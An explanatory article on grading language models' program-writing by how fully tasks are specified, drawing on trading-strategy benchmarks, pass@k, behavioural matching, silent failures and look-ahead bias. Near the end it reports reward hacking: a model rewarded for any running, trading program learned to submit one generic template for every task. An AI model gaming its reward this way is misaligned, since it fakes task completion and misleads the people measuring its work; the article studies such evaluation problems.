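# Grading program-writing tests for language models by how much of the specification is given: explicit rules, inferred parameters and goal-only instructions

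## Specifications, programs and the three tiers

A specification-to-program test measures how well a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to write text and code) turns a description into a working program. Testers run the model's code and score what it does. Some of these tests sort their tasks by how much of the program the description specifies. Some descriptions give every rule and number, so the model only has to translate them into code, while others leave out some of the numbers. The rest give little more than a goal, so the model has to invent the rules before it can code them. The sorting is meant to separate skill at writing code from skill at deciding what the code should do. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what counts as a right answer in each kind of task.

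### Running the code and scoring it

The specification is all the information the model gets about what the program must do, including the task sentence and any worked examples, documentation and reference material in the prompt. A short task sentence with a page of formulas can be a more complete specification than a long paragraph alone.

Many tests follow the pattern of HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). For each problem, the model receives a function's name and inputs and a short comment on what the function should return, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest. A test program then runs the finished function in a sealed-off environment and compares its outputs with the right ones, using an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The model does not see these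 hidden tests while it writes, and its function has to pass all of them.

Comparing the model's text with a sample solution is simpler than running the code but less reliable, because many different programs compute the same function. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often shared more wording with the sample solution than correct ones did. Running the code avoids this problem, but a wrong program can still pass a short list of tests. A later extension, HumanEval+, therefore adds roughly 764 test cases to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

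A model that writes a program twice may write two different programs, so the usual score is a probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, testers draw n programs from the model, count the c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs, out of the n, that contain no passing program. If 2 of 5 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, and its estimates are too low on average. The final score is the mean over all problems. It depends heavily on k. Codex, the 2021 model for which OpenAI built HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

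Instead of a list of tests, testers can use a reference program, whose behaviour counts as correct by definition, and compare it with the model's program on the same inputs. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) does this for trading strategies. Both programs step through the same price history in 15-minute intervals, and they are behaviourally equivalent if they ask for the same position at every step. Programs with quite different code can be equivalent, and a single "less than" in place of a "greater than" can break the match. The comparison also catches silent failures, in which a program runs without an error but does not do what the user asked.

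Hidden tests and reference programs both yield a fidelity score, which measures how closely the program does what the user asked. An outcome score measures how good the program's results are, whatever rules it follows. For a trading program, the outcome score could be the investment return or the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a baseline divided by the variability of that return.

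A function that sorts a list as the user asked has produced a good result, but a trading program often does what the user asked and still loses money. The median reference program in *MintEval* loses 35.1% over two years, nearly all of it to trading costs, and a model that reproduces such a program exactly still gets full marks for fidelity. If the test scored returns instead, a model that ignored the instruction and never traded would finish about 35 percentage points ahead of that exact copy. For this reason, Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich (2026), in *QuantCode Model*, keep profit out of their success criterion. They argue that rewarding returns would change the problem from code generation to strategy discovery and could favour programs that depart from the request.

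### One strategy, described three ways

The relative strength index, or RSI, is a number between 0 and 100 that compares how much a price has recently risen with how much it has fallen. StockCharts' *Relative Strength Index (RSI)* gives the formula as 100 − 100/(1 + RS), where RS is the average gain G divided by the average loss L, by default over 14 days. This equals 100 × G/(G + L), so an RSI of 30 means that rises made up 30% of the recent movement and falls 70%. By convention, a stock with an RSI below 30 is "oversold", meaning that it has fallen so fast that traders expect a rebound, and one with an RSI above 70 is "overbought".

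Suppose a trader wants a program that uses this number, and describes it in one of three ways:

- Buy when the 14-day RSI is below 30, sell when it is above 70.
- Buy when the stock is oversold, sell when it is overbought.
- Design a strategy that profits from reversals and limits losses.

The trader may have the same program in mind each time, but the number of other programs that fit the words changes. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give a notation for this. A description d admits a set of programs I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, and the intended program P* is one member of the set. Their example is a task from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, which asks for the maximum value of a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. A natural reading is the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest whole number, and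 the description does not say which is meant.

Many programs do the same thing, so it makes sense to count behaviours rather than programs. Richter and Papadakis treat two programs as the same if they give the same output on every input in a test set. They use these definitions to study descriptions with gaps, some of which they introduce on purpose. A tiered test also has gaps by design, and the size and shape of I(d) define each tier.

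### The tiers as sets of admissible programs

The three-tier scheme and its labels, white-box, grey-box and black-box, come from *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), a test of trading-strategy code. The plainer names explicit, parameter-inference and goal-only describe what the model is given.

In the explicit (white-box) tier, the description gives every rule and every value. It allows only one behaviour, though many different programs can produce it. A suitable scoring rule is equality, meaning that the program should behave as the reference program does on every input the testers try.

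The RSI sentence does not quite reach that ideal. It leaves out what the program should do while the RSI is between 30 and 70, though presumably it should keep whatever position it has. It also leaves out whether to trade at the day's closing price or the next morning's opening price, how much of the money to use, and whether "sell" means only selling the stock it holds or also betting on a fall. Even "14-day RSI" can have more than one value. After the first 14 days, each new average is 13/14 of the previous average plus 1/14 of the current day's move, so the result depends slightly on how far back the calculation begins. If one program computes 29.9 and another computes 30.1 on the same day, only the first buys. StockCharts begins at least 250 data points back where it can, and warns that a shorter history gives somewhat different values.

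Ordinary programming has the same trouble. In HumanEval's problem 154, a program must check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside the first. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that the description doesn't specify the result when the second word is empty, and that both "true" and "false" are plausible.

Explicit tasks therefore depend on the material around the task sentence. The instructions in *MintEval* come with a document of conventions, for instance that the entry price is the closing price of the interval that gave the signal. *AlphaForgeBench* provides the RSI as a precomputed column, which removes the question of where the averaging starts. A definition of "specification" that covered only the task sentence would make many explicit tasks look vaguer than they are.

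In the parameter-inference tier (grey-box), the description gives the structure of the program but leaves out values or definitions. An example is "Buy when oversold, sell when overbought." If the model chooses the RSI as its measure, it must still choose from a family of programs P(w, l, u), where w is the number of days, l the buying level and u the selling level. The explicit version of the task specifies one program in this family, P(14, 30, 70).

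Other parameter values are also defensible. StockCharts mentions using levels of 20 and 80 to get fewer signals, and says some short-term traders combine those levels with a 2-day RSI. Fidelity's *Relative Strength Index (RSI)* suggests raising the upper level from 70 to 80 for a stock that keeps reaching 70. Programs with these different values trade on different days from one another. Some values, however, fit no reading of the sentence. P(14, 70, 30) buys whenever the RSI is below 70 and sells whenever it is above 30, so at an RSI of 50 its rules call for buying and selling at once.

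If the test is meant to show whether the model chose sensibly, its scoring rule should set a range of acceptable values and pass any program that behaves like some member of the family within that range. Requiring equality with one reference would fail a model for picking 20 and 80, as plenty of traders do.

Frochte and Schmidt (2026) came to a similar rule in engineering in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*. They asked language models to build simulations of devices, such as a battery-driven motor, from a description and measurements. They accepted any model in the admissible set, rather than requiring a single reference model, because the description left parts of the structure open and the measurements could not always distinguish physically different designs.

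This rule requires someone to decide which values are acceptable. A buying level of 25 surely is and one of 60 surely is not, but 40 is a matter of judgement. Testers can avoid that judgement by accepting only the textbook values, but the task then mostly measures whether the model knows the textbook. An acceptable value may also differ from the one the user wanted, as when a trader who had 20 in mind receives a program that uses 30.

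In the goal-only (black-box) tier, the description gives an objective and perhaps some constraints, but no rules. For example, "Design a strategy that profits from reversals and limits losses" does not specify the RSI or any other indicator. Any program that runs and respects the constraints is admissible, and there is no required behaviour for it to match. Testers can instead rank programs by how well they serve the goal, which requires an outcome score.

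The choice of outcome score then implicitly completes the specification. The sentence does not fix how much profit is worth how much loss, but Sharpe ratio, total return and largest fall from peak each imply an answer. These scores can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. An outcome score can also reward the wrong behavior. In a market that rises throughout, a program that buys on the first day and never sells will score very well without profiting from a single reversal.

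In the RSI example, the three sets are nested. The program that buys when the RSI is below 30 and sells when it is above 70 is the correct answer to the explicit description, an acceptable answer to the "oversold" one, and a legitimate entry under the goal-only one, though perhaps a weak entry because nothing in it limits losses. A model could submit that program all three times and receive "correct", "acceptable" and, say, a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. These marks have no common unit, so the difference between them does not by itself measure how much harder the vaguer task was.

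### Other meanings of white, grey and black box

In the three-tier scheme, the colours indicate how much information the model gets about the program it has to write. The same words have established meanings in neighbouring fields, and some of those meanings are nearly the opposite.

In software testing, the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe the tester's access to finished code. *White Box Testing*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines that method by substantial knowledge of a system's internal structure and implementation. Grey-box testing assumes some such knowledge, according to NIST's *focused testing*. In black-box testing, according to Electropedia's *black-box testing* (2015), the tester chooses test cases using only the functional specification. The black-box tester therefore works from a specification of the program's behaviour, which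 a black-box task in the three-tier scheme withholds from the model. HumanEval's hidden tests check only outputs, so they would be black-box tests in the tester's sense, even when they check a program from the white-box tier.

Engineers classify simulations as white-box, grey-box or black-box by how much of a system's inner workings they contain. Frochte and Schmidt describe a continuum from white-box to black-box models. The equations of a white-box model follow from physics, and its parameters are properties of the device, such as its dimensions and materials. A black-box model is a curve fitted to measurements, without any description of what happens inside the system. In grey-box identification, a person supplies the model's structure and estimates its parameters from measured data.

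This comes close to the parameter-inference tier. The one large difference is that the engineer can check parameter values against measurements, whereas a model that has to put a number on "oversold" may have only convention to go on. Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, use "grey-box" more loosely still, for a disease simulation whose code the analyst can read in full but whose parameters interact in ways that are hard to predict.

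In optimisation, a black box is a function that one can query but not inspect. *SCOPE* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which a solver can learn the value of a candidate solution only by submitting it, and has a limited number of submissions. A goal-only task need not allow any queries. The model gets the goal in words and writes one program without learning anything about its score beforehand.

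## What models scored on the three tiers

On *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested six models from late 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models answered 270 queries that GPT-5.2 had written, 90 each for Level 1 (explicit), Level 2 (parameter inference) and Level 3 (goal-only), with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard queries.

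For every query, each model wrote five programs at temperature 0 and five at temperature 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0 the model picks the most likely word, though repeated runs can still differ a little. A backtest then simulated how each of the 16,200 programs would have traded on daily prices from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025, for Bitcoin, Ether and the shares of Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. A program could hold the asset or cash, but it could not borrow or bet on a fall in price.

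The paper's main text gives a fixed cost of 0.1% per trade, but an appendix describes trading as free. On a separate set of queries, the programs typically made 100 to 200 trades over the five years, so a 0.1% charge would lower the yearly return by very roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. The models traded about equally often, so the charge probably affects the size of the scores more than their ranking.

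### Scores by level

The main score is the Sharpe ratio, averaged over queries, runs and assets. At temperature 0 the results were:

| Model | Level 1 (explicit) | Level 2 (parameter inference) | Level 3 (goal only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.561 | 0.401 | 0.329 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.532 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.545 | 0.604 | 0.734 |
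| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.532 | 0.401 | 0.331 |
| Mean of the six | 0.546 | 0.458 | 0.462 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.029 | 0.238 | 0.405 |

Compared with Level 1, the gap between the best and worst models is eight times as wide at Level 2 and fourteen times as wide at Level 3. The average score falls by 16% from Level 1 to Level 2, then holds steady because three models improve at Level 3 and three get worse. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the average would fall from 0.429 to 0.407.

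Zhang and colleagues interpret the three levels as tests of different abilities. They call the translation of stated rules "near-saturated", meaning that the best models have little room left to improve. They attribute the wider gap at Level 2 to differences in financial knowledge, which a model needs to choose a sensible threshold or time window. They think Level 3 tests the ability to design a strategy. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek comes first at Level 1 and last at Level 3, while Gemini 3 Pro rises from the middle of the ranking to a clear lead.

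Crashes explain little of this. The paper reports a pass@1 of 97.9% at temperature 0, and at least 96% at every level. But a "pass" only means that the program ran in the backtest. Nobody tested whether it did what the query said. The paper's interpretation therefore relies on the Sharpe ratio and assumes that a higher ratio means a better answer.

### The small differences at Level 1

An average over 90 queries would come out somewhat differently with another 90 queries of the same kind. At Level 1 the scores have a standard deviation s of about 0.3. The paper labels this figure in different ways in different places, but its size best fits the spread between queries. Repeated runs of one query differ far less, by about 0.02 to 0.06 on the separate query set. The standard error of one model's average is then

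$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.032$$

It is √2 times as large, or 0.045, for the difference between two models with independent errors. The whole Level 1 range, from DeepSeek down to Grok, is 0.029, so on this calculation the ranking could be due to chance.

The errors are not independent, however, because all six models answered the same queries. A batch of unprofitable rules drags every model down together and leaves the differences alone. If ρ is the correlation between two models' scores across queries, the standard error of their difference is

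$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With ρ = 0.95, which is plausible for programs that implement the same rules, the standard error is 0.010, and the gap between DeepSeek and Grok is nearly three standard errors. The paper does not give the correlations, but DeepSeek also ranks first and Grok last at temperature 0.7, so their programs probably behave a little differently on these queries. The four models in between are within 0.006 of one another, and some swap places when the temperature changes.

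Even if DeepSeek's small advantage is real, it would not make DeepSeek the best translator. A perfect translation of a stated rule earns exactly what the rule earns, so if the four models in the middle follow the rules, DeepSeek's advantage comes from something the queries did not ask for. It may also come from missing programs. Only 93.7% of DeepSeek's first attempts ran, the lowest rate of the six models, and an average that leaves out failures covers a slightly different mix of tasks.

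The differences at Level 3 are much larger than chance would produce. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by 0.20, which is about six standard errors even without accounting for the fact that both models answered the same queries. But the bottom three models score within 0.007 of one another, so DeepSeek's fall into that group is meaningful but its last place within it is not.

The average score fell by 0.088 from Level 1 to Level 2, but this drop is less certain than it looks. The levels use different queries, so scores can't be compared query by query to reduce the noise. If the six models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, the drop is only about two standard errors.

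### What a faithful program earns

Scores differ far more between the difficulty grades within Level 1, the fully specified tier, than between the levels. The six models averaged 0.851 on the easy Level 1 queries, 0.253 on the medium ones and 0.533 on the hard ones. The medium score is the lowest in the whole test, below that of the hardest goal-only tasks.

The rules of medium complexity seem to earn little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of them are especially hard to translate, but this seems less likely because the six models' scores are so close at Level 1. If the models struggled with a rule, they would presumably get it wrong in different ways, and their scores would spread out.

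The paper's example of a medium rule shows how this can happen. The rule is to buy when the RSI is below 30 and the closing price is above its 20-day moving average, which gives recent prices more weight. But after a fall steep enough to push the RSI that low, the price is usually below that average. The two conditions rarely hold on the same day, so a program that follows the rule hardly ever buys. A program that mistakenly joined them with "or" would buy far more often and would probably score better in a rising market.

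The effect of buying more often is easy to work out. Suppose a program holds an asset on a share f of all days and picks those days with no idea of what the price will do next. Let the asset's average yearly return above the baseline be μ and its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return, be σ. The program earns fμ on average. Its variance is about fσ², so its volatility is √f × σ, and

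$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{f\mu}{\sqrt{f}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{f}\times\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

A program that holds the asset on a random quarter of days gets half the Sharpe ratio of one that holds it throughout. If the asset rises over the period, a program can score higher without any skill by holding it on more days.

This is also why equal returns at Level 1 do not show that the programs followed the rules. Suppose a rule holds the asset on half of all days and has no power to predict prices. A program with the comparison sign reversed would hold it on the other half. This program and a correct one would make opposite choices every day, but f would be one half for both and their expected Sharpe ratios would be the same.

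The averages can also mask other errors. Six models may misread an ambiguous rule in the same way and so earn the same returns. Some hard queries at Level 1 specify a half-sized position when the signal is weak, but the paper describes the backtest's positions as all or nothing. If that description is right, a program that ignored the half positions would lose no marks.

None of this makes it likely that the programs were mostly wrong. At Level 1 the six models also have similar volatility, from 21.5% to 22.6%, and a similar average largest fall from a peak, from 15.5% to 16.3%. Unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce such close results. The models' programs probably make similar trades on most queries, but only a comparison with a reference program would show whether those trades follow the query.

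### Level 3 and time in the market

In a goal-only task the model itself decides how often its program is in the market. The paper does not report the share of days on which programs held the asset, but it does report volatility, which rises with that share. Set beside the Sharpe ratios for Level 3 at temperature 0, the figures look like this:

| Model | Sharpe ratio | Volatility | Sharpe ratio ÷ volatility |
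|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.734 | 0.334 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.532 | 0.216 | 2.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.507 | 0.212 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.336 | 0.143 | 2.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.331 | 0.140 | 2.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.329 | 0.142 | 2.32 |

The two orders are the same except that Grok and DeepSeek change places at the bottom. At temperature 0.7 they match exactly.

The last column divides each model's Sharpe ratio by its volatility. If models differ only in the fraction of time f that their programs spend in the market, both quantities grow in proportion to √f, so the quotient should be the same for every model. It varies by only about 12%, while the best Sharpe ratio is more than twice the worst. A model with better timing would normally have a higher quotient, and Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest.

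This evidence is indirect and comes from only six models. Volatility is also an imperfect measure of time invested, since a program may choose unusually calm or volatile days. The common quotient doesn't prove that the models lack skill, because all six might be equally good at timing the market. Still, the simplest explanation for the Level 3 ranking is that Gemini 3 Pro's programs stayed in the market longer, during a period when doing so was profitable.

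Zhang and colleagues do not report a buy-and-hold baseline, which is what an investor would have earned by buying each asset on the first day and never selling. Without it, readers cannot tell whether even Gemini 3 Pro's 0.734 is better than buying and holding. The paper does mention that trading agents in an earlier benchmark struggled to beat this baseline.

The typical volatilities the paper gives for the seven assets allow a rough estimate of time invested. They range from 25–30% for Apple and Microsoft to 80–100% for Ether, and their midpoints average about 50%. Under the formula above, Gemini 3 Pro's volatility of 33% corresponds to holding the asset on about 45% of days, and DeepSeek's 14% to about 8%. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that the weaker models' programs held cash on most days.

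The programs' returns on Nvidia were unexpectedly low. The paper reports that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 800% from their 2022 low, yet the programs' average return on the stock, over all three levels, was between 0.1% and 1.1% a year. Programs that held it on a decent share of days, even days chosen at random, should have earned far more. The paper cites the stock's volatility and rapid price movements. A fault in the price data or the backtest could also be the cause, and a buy-and-hold run would have been a quick way to check.

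Gemini 3 Pro arguably deserves its lead on queries that ask for high returns, because deciding how much to invest is part of designing a strategy. But GPT-5.2 wrote conservative, balanced and aggressive queries in equal numbers, and the conservative style calls for smaller positions and less frequent trading. A model that followed those instructions would spend less time in the market and score lower. Some Level 3 queries also limit the largest fall from a peak. That fall averaged 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro's programs, against 10.5% to 15.9% for the other models, and none of the paper's metrics checks whether a program stayed within the limit in its query.

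Zhang and colleagues report six metrics, including the Sharpe ratio, and note that the models with the highest returns also have the highest volatility and the deepest falls. They describe this as a stable difference in appetite for risk, which is close to the market-exposure account and hard to reconcile with the claim that Level 3 reveals superior design. The Calmar ratio, which divides the yearly return by the largest fall, is also evidence against that claim. At Level 3, Gemini 3 Pro ranks last on this ratio at temperature 0, with 1.43 against GPT-5.2's 1.61, and fourth at temperature 0.7.

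Their other defence is a second set of 633 queries, drawn from real strategies in brokers' reports, research papers and trading platforms. Gemini 3 Pro leads there too, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.449, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude, the same top three as on the tiered queries. This is good evidence that the artificial queries did not distort the overall ranking much. GPT-5.2 also gained no visible advantage from having written the artificial queries, since its overall score on them is the lowest of the six models.

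But the real queries covered the same seven assets over the same five years, so a model that tends to stay invested would do well on both sets. The Sharpe ratio divided by volatility is again nearly constant, between 1.9 and 2.1. The real queries also aren't divided into levels, so they can't confirm what the levels measure.

The five years were chosen to include good and bad markets, among them the slump of 2022, so that no style of trading would have a built-in advantage. But being invested is still an advantage if prices end well above where they began, even with a bad year in the middle. Five years is also a short time for measuring a Sharpe ratio. The average yearly return over T years has a standard error of σ/√T, so the Sharpe ratio of a single asset held throughout has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.45 for five years. More queries would not reduce that error, because they would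 all run on the same prices.

The paper describes its results as "controlled measures of strategy design quality" rather than forecasts of profit. That caution is sensible, since the simulation covers one asset at a time and leaves out the price changes that a trader's own orders cause. But the main difficulty is that if time in the market drives the scores, they are a poor measure of design quality even inside the simulation.

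### Prices the models may have known

The models' training data may also have included information about how the test period turned out. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading with language models, describes look-ahead bias as the use of future information in training or evaluation, which makes results look better than they would be in live trading. The backtest guards against the most obvious form by giving the program only the previous 300 days of prices on each simulated day, but it doesn't control for what the model learned before it wrote the program.

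*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how such knowledge gets in, using the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 when it won a loan to make drug ingredients. A model's training text probably contains both the announcement and the next day's reports of the surge, so a model asked to forecast the share price from the announcement may be recalling what happened. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect by comparing models trained only on text up to a given date with counterparts also trained on later text, using both to predict share prices from news. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third family showed no such gain.

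Those models knew which company the news was about. In *AlphaForgeBench*, the model doesn't know which asset its program will trade, and the same program runs on all seven assets, so the model can't easily use a memory that Nvidia soared in 2023. The price data that the program receives include dates, so the model could in principle write a program that stays out of the market in 2022, but anyone who read the code would notice.

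A vaguer kind of hindsight is more plausible, because the models' training data presumably includes a good deal of commentary on which trading rules did well in recent years, and "stay invested" was one of the better ones. At Level 1, GPT-5.2 wrote the rules, so any hindsight in them is the same for all six models. At Level 3, any hindsight comes from each model's own training. This could widen the gap between models at Level 3 without affecting Level 1, which is the pattern the paper attributes to design ability. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

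In a separate experiment, in which models chose daily Bitcoin trades themselves, Zhang and colleagues used only prices from 2025 because some models might have trained on earlier market data. The tiered test includes four of those earlier years. Scoring each program only on prices from after its model's training data ends would avoid this problem, but for models from late 2025 that leaves perhaps a year at most, and the standard error of a single asset's Sharpe ratio over one year is about 1. Running the same programs on 2026 prices as well would add data that none of the six models can have trained on.

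## Fully stated rules: does the program follow them?

The near-equal Sharpe ratios at Level 1 do not show whether the models' programs follow the rules in the queries. Wang and colleagues compared programs' actions instead of their returns, using rules with every value stated. They found that even a strong 2026 model often wrote programs that ran and traded but departed from their instructions.

### How the test works

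*MintEval* starts with a program and derives the description from it. Wang and colleagues assembled their reference programs automatically from 20 building blocks: six trading signals, two filters, three rules for sizing a position and nine for limiting risk. Each program combines one signal with a direction, a filter, a sizing rule and one to three risk rules. In one of the harder combinations, the stop (the price at which the program exits a trade that moves against it) starts to follow the market only after the trade has broken even. They generated 15,000 such programs, dropped the few that rarely traded or lost half their money almost immediately, and chose 800 of the rest as tasks.

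A language model then rewrote each program as a message in trading-desk slang, typically about 96 words long. Automatic checks rejected any message that left out a parameter value or contained anything resembling code. A model from a different company then had to identify the blocks and values each message described. If its answer was wrong, the message was sent back for another attempt. This check confirmed 780 of the 800 messages and gave no result for the other 20 because the reading model failed on them.

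The model under test receives the message and the document of conventions, and writes its own program. Both programs then run on the same Bitcoin prices. At every 15-minute step, or bar, each returns a position from −1 (a full bet on a fall) to 1 (fully invested). The main score is

$$\text{ActionMatch} = \frac{\text{active bars on which both programs want the same position}}{\text{all active bars}}$$

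where a bar is active if at least one of the programs holds or wants a position. Suppose that in 1,000 bars the reference program makes a single trade lasting 100 bars, and the model's program makes the same trade but enters and leaves ten bars late. The two agree on 90 of 110 active bars, so ActionMatch is 0.82. Counting the idle bars as well would give 0.98 and hide the delay.

A program counts as a silent failure if it runs but scores below 0.9. The cut-off is a convention. GPT-5.4-mini, a low-cost model, fails silently on 72.9% of the 800 tasks at 0.9, compared with 65.5% at 0.8 and 84.0% at 0.99.

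Many of the rules also require memory. A program that must sell at 2% below its entry price has to store that price when it buys and look it up at every later bar. State span is the age of a stored value, in bars, when the program reads it. Wang and colleagues grade each task by the longest span in the reference program's run, so a task with a two-day trade of this kind has a span of about 190 bars. The span is almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with the length of the program's description, so they can study memory separately from the number of rules.

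### What the programs did

Wang and colleagues could afford to test only one leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, and only on 200 of the tasks. On those tasks the five models scored as follows, with ActionMatch averaged over the programs that ran:

| Model | Ran | ActionMatch | Exact matches | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0.889 | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 0.575 | 8.5% | 71.0% |
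| Claude Haiku | 95.5% | 0.420 | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 63.5% | 0.181 | 0.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 33.0% | 0.076 | 0% | 33.0% |

With 200 tasks, the standard error of Opus 5.5's silent-failure rate is about 3 percentage points. On the 55 tasks where it failed silently, the averages imply that its programs agreed with the reference on only 60% to 65% of active bars, so on average they were far from correct. The smallest Qwen model has a low silent-failure rate only because two thirds of its programs crashed, and all the programs that ran failed silently.

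Comparing returns alone would have missed many of these failures. On the full set of 800 tasks, half of the GPT-5.4-mini programs that ran finished the two years within 4.4 percentage points of the reference program's return, but fewer than a quarter of them reached an ActionMatch of 0.9. So on at least a quarter of all tasks, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program that failed silently but earned close to the reference return.

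Some of the mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. One strategy might require buying when the price rises above its highest level of the last 20 bars. If the program includes the current bar in those 20, the price can never exceed the maximum, and the program never buys. Other programs recalculated the stop at every bar from the latest closing price instead of setting it from the entry price. The stop then falls with the market, so a slow decline never triggers it, however large the loss becomes.

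Tasks that require longer memory are harder for the smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini's ActionMatch falls from 0.674 on the fifth of tasks with the shortest state spans to 0.473 on the fifth with the longest, and Haiku's falls from 0.515 to 0.315. Part of the decline comes from the kinds of rules that require long memory. Across the models, a tenfold longer span lowers ActionMatch by 0.065, but by 0.041 after controlling for the blocks in each program and the number of values it stores. Opus 5.5's score does not decline (0.864 on the shortest spans and 0.884 on the longest), so its remaining errors must have some other cause.

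*Market-Bench* (2025) also compares programs with a reference, testing thirteen models on three standard strategies. Here too, programs that run are often wrong. Qwen3 Max's programs ran every time but sometimes produced inaccurate profit histories.

The claim that translating stated rules is "near-saturated" looks too strong for rules that require memory. These results don't prove that the Level 1 programs in AlphaForgeBench were wrong, since the two trading tests share no models, and a stop that requires storing the entry price is harder to code than a rule that uses only the current RSI and moving average.

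### Misreading or miscoding

A model can write a wrong program because it misunderstood the message or because it failed to code what it understood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues gave the models a menu of the building blocks and also scored each model's account of which blocks and values the message described. GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and the larger Qwen model got about 94% of these items right. Of the 1,767 programs that ran and for which the model had identified every item correctly, 79.2% still scored below 0.9. The rate was 66.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 93.4% for Qwen. The experiment did not include Opus 5.5, so these rates apply only to weaker models.

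Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is implementing rules that persist over time. The menu's small effect supports this conclusion, since it raised GPT-5.4-mini's average ActionMatch only from 0.544 to 0.582. But a "correct reading" here means choosing the right names and numbers. A model could correctly pick a 2% trailing stop from the menu and still not know whether the stop should follow the closing price or the highest price within each bar. Some of the 79.2% may therefore be misunderstandings that the menu was too coarse to reveal.

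The same weakness affects the check on the messages. The reading model also had the menu, so it could recognise a block from a phrase that would not be enough to rebuild it. During calibration it missed two ambiguities, which Wang and colleagues resolved by adding conventions to the document that every model receives. Other ambiguities may remain, and each would make a sensible program look like a silent failure.

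The test also covers one market over one two-year period, with one program per model and task. Its strategies are random combinations of rules. A language model wrote the messages, so they may be easier for other language models than a real trader's messages would be. Opus 5.5 helped write the reference library and the conventions, which could have raised its score. There is no human baseline yet, so nobody knows how often a competent programmer with the same message would match the reference.

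### Reading the code instead of running it

If a description was made from an existing program, that program can serve as the reference. Descriptions by real traders don't come with a reference program, so someone has to write one or find another way to check the code.

*QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. Its tasks are 400 descriptions of trading strategies, nearly half of them from Reddit. A program passes if its syntax is valid, it runs on historical prices, it makes at least one trade and the judge accepts it. The judge reads the description and the code, and checks that the program uses the requested indicators, implements the main rules for entering and leaving trades, and is more than a generic template. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all four stages on 75.8% of tasks at the first attempt, and on 97.5% when it could see its errors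 and try up to ten times.

Most failing programs fail before they reach the judge. Across all models, 26.8% of first attempts crashed in the backtest and 17.8% never traded. The judge rejected only 2.7%, accepting about 95% of the programs that reached it.

Wang and colleagues tried this judge on their own tasks, with the original prompt and its default model, Claude Sonnet 4. It accepted all 200 of Opus 5.5's programs, including the 55 silent failures, and all 163 of the GPT-5.4-mini programs it assessed, including 120 silent failures. When Wang and colleagues paired instructions with code for a different kind of strategy, the judge rejected all seven pairs, so it can apparently recognise code for the wrong strategy but misses faults in code for the right one.

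Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and ran here with its reasoning mode off, so a newer judge with reasoning on might do better. The prompt also requires the key logic rather than exact behaviour, so a stop with the wrong anchor may pass. Khoroshilov and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss subtle mismatches. They keep it because of training experiments in which a model earned rewards for any program that ran and traded. The model learned to submit the same working template for every task, and adding the judge to the reward stopped this. In the follow-up work on training, however, Chernysh and colleagues use the same kind of judge to validate the programs a model learns from, so programs that fail silently could end up among the examples.

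A correct program can also fail the requirement to trade at least once. For example, the earlier rule that combines a low RSI with a price above its 20-day average might never trigger in a given stretch of prices.

*SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses the program's behaviour less directly. Its fidelity score comes mainly from language models' ratings of a "strategy card", a summary of the rules that each tested model must submit with its code. Automatic checks penalise a model that changes the rules between revisions. But the experiment with the menu showed that weaker models can summarise a strategy perfectly and then code it wrongly, so a good card is weak evidence that the program follows the rules.

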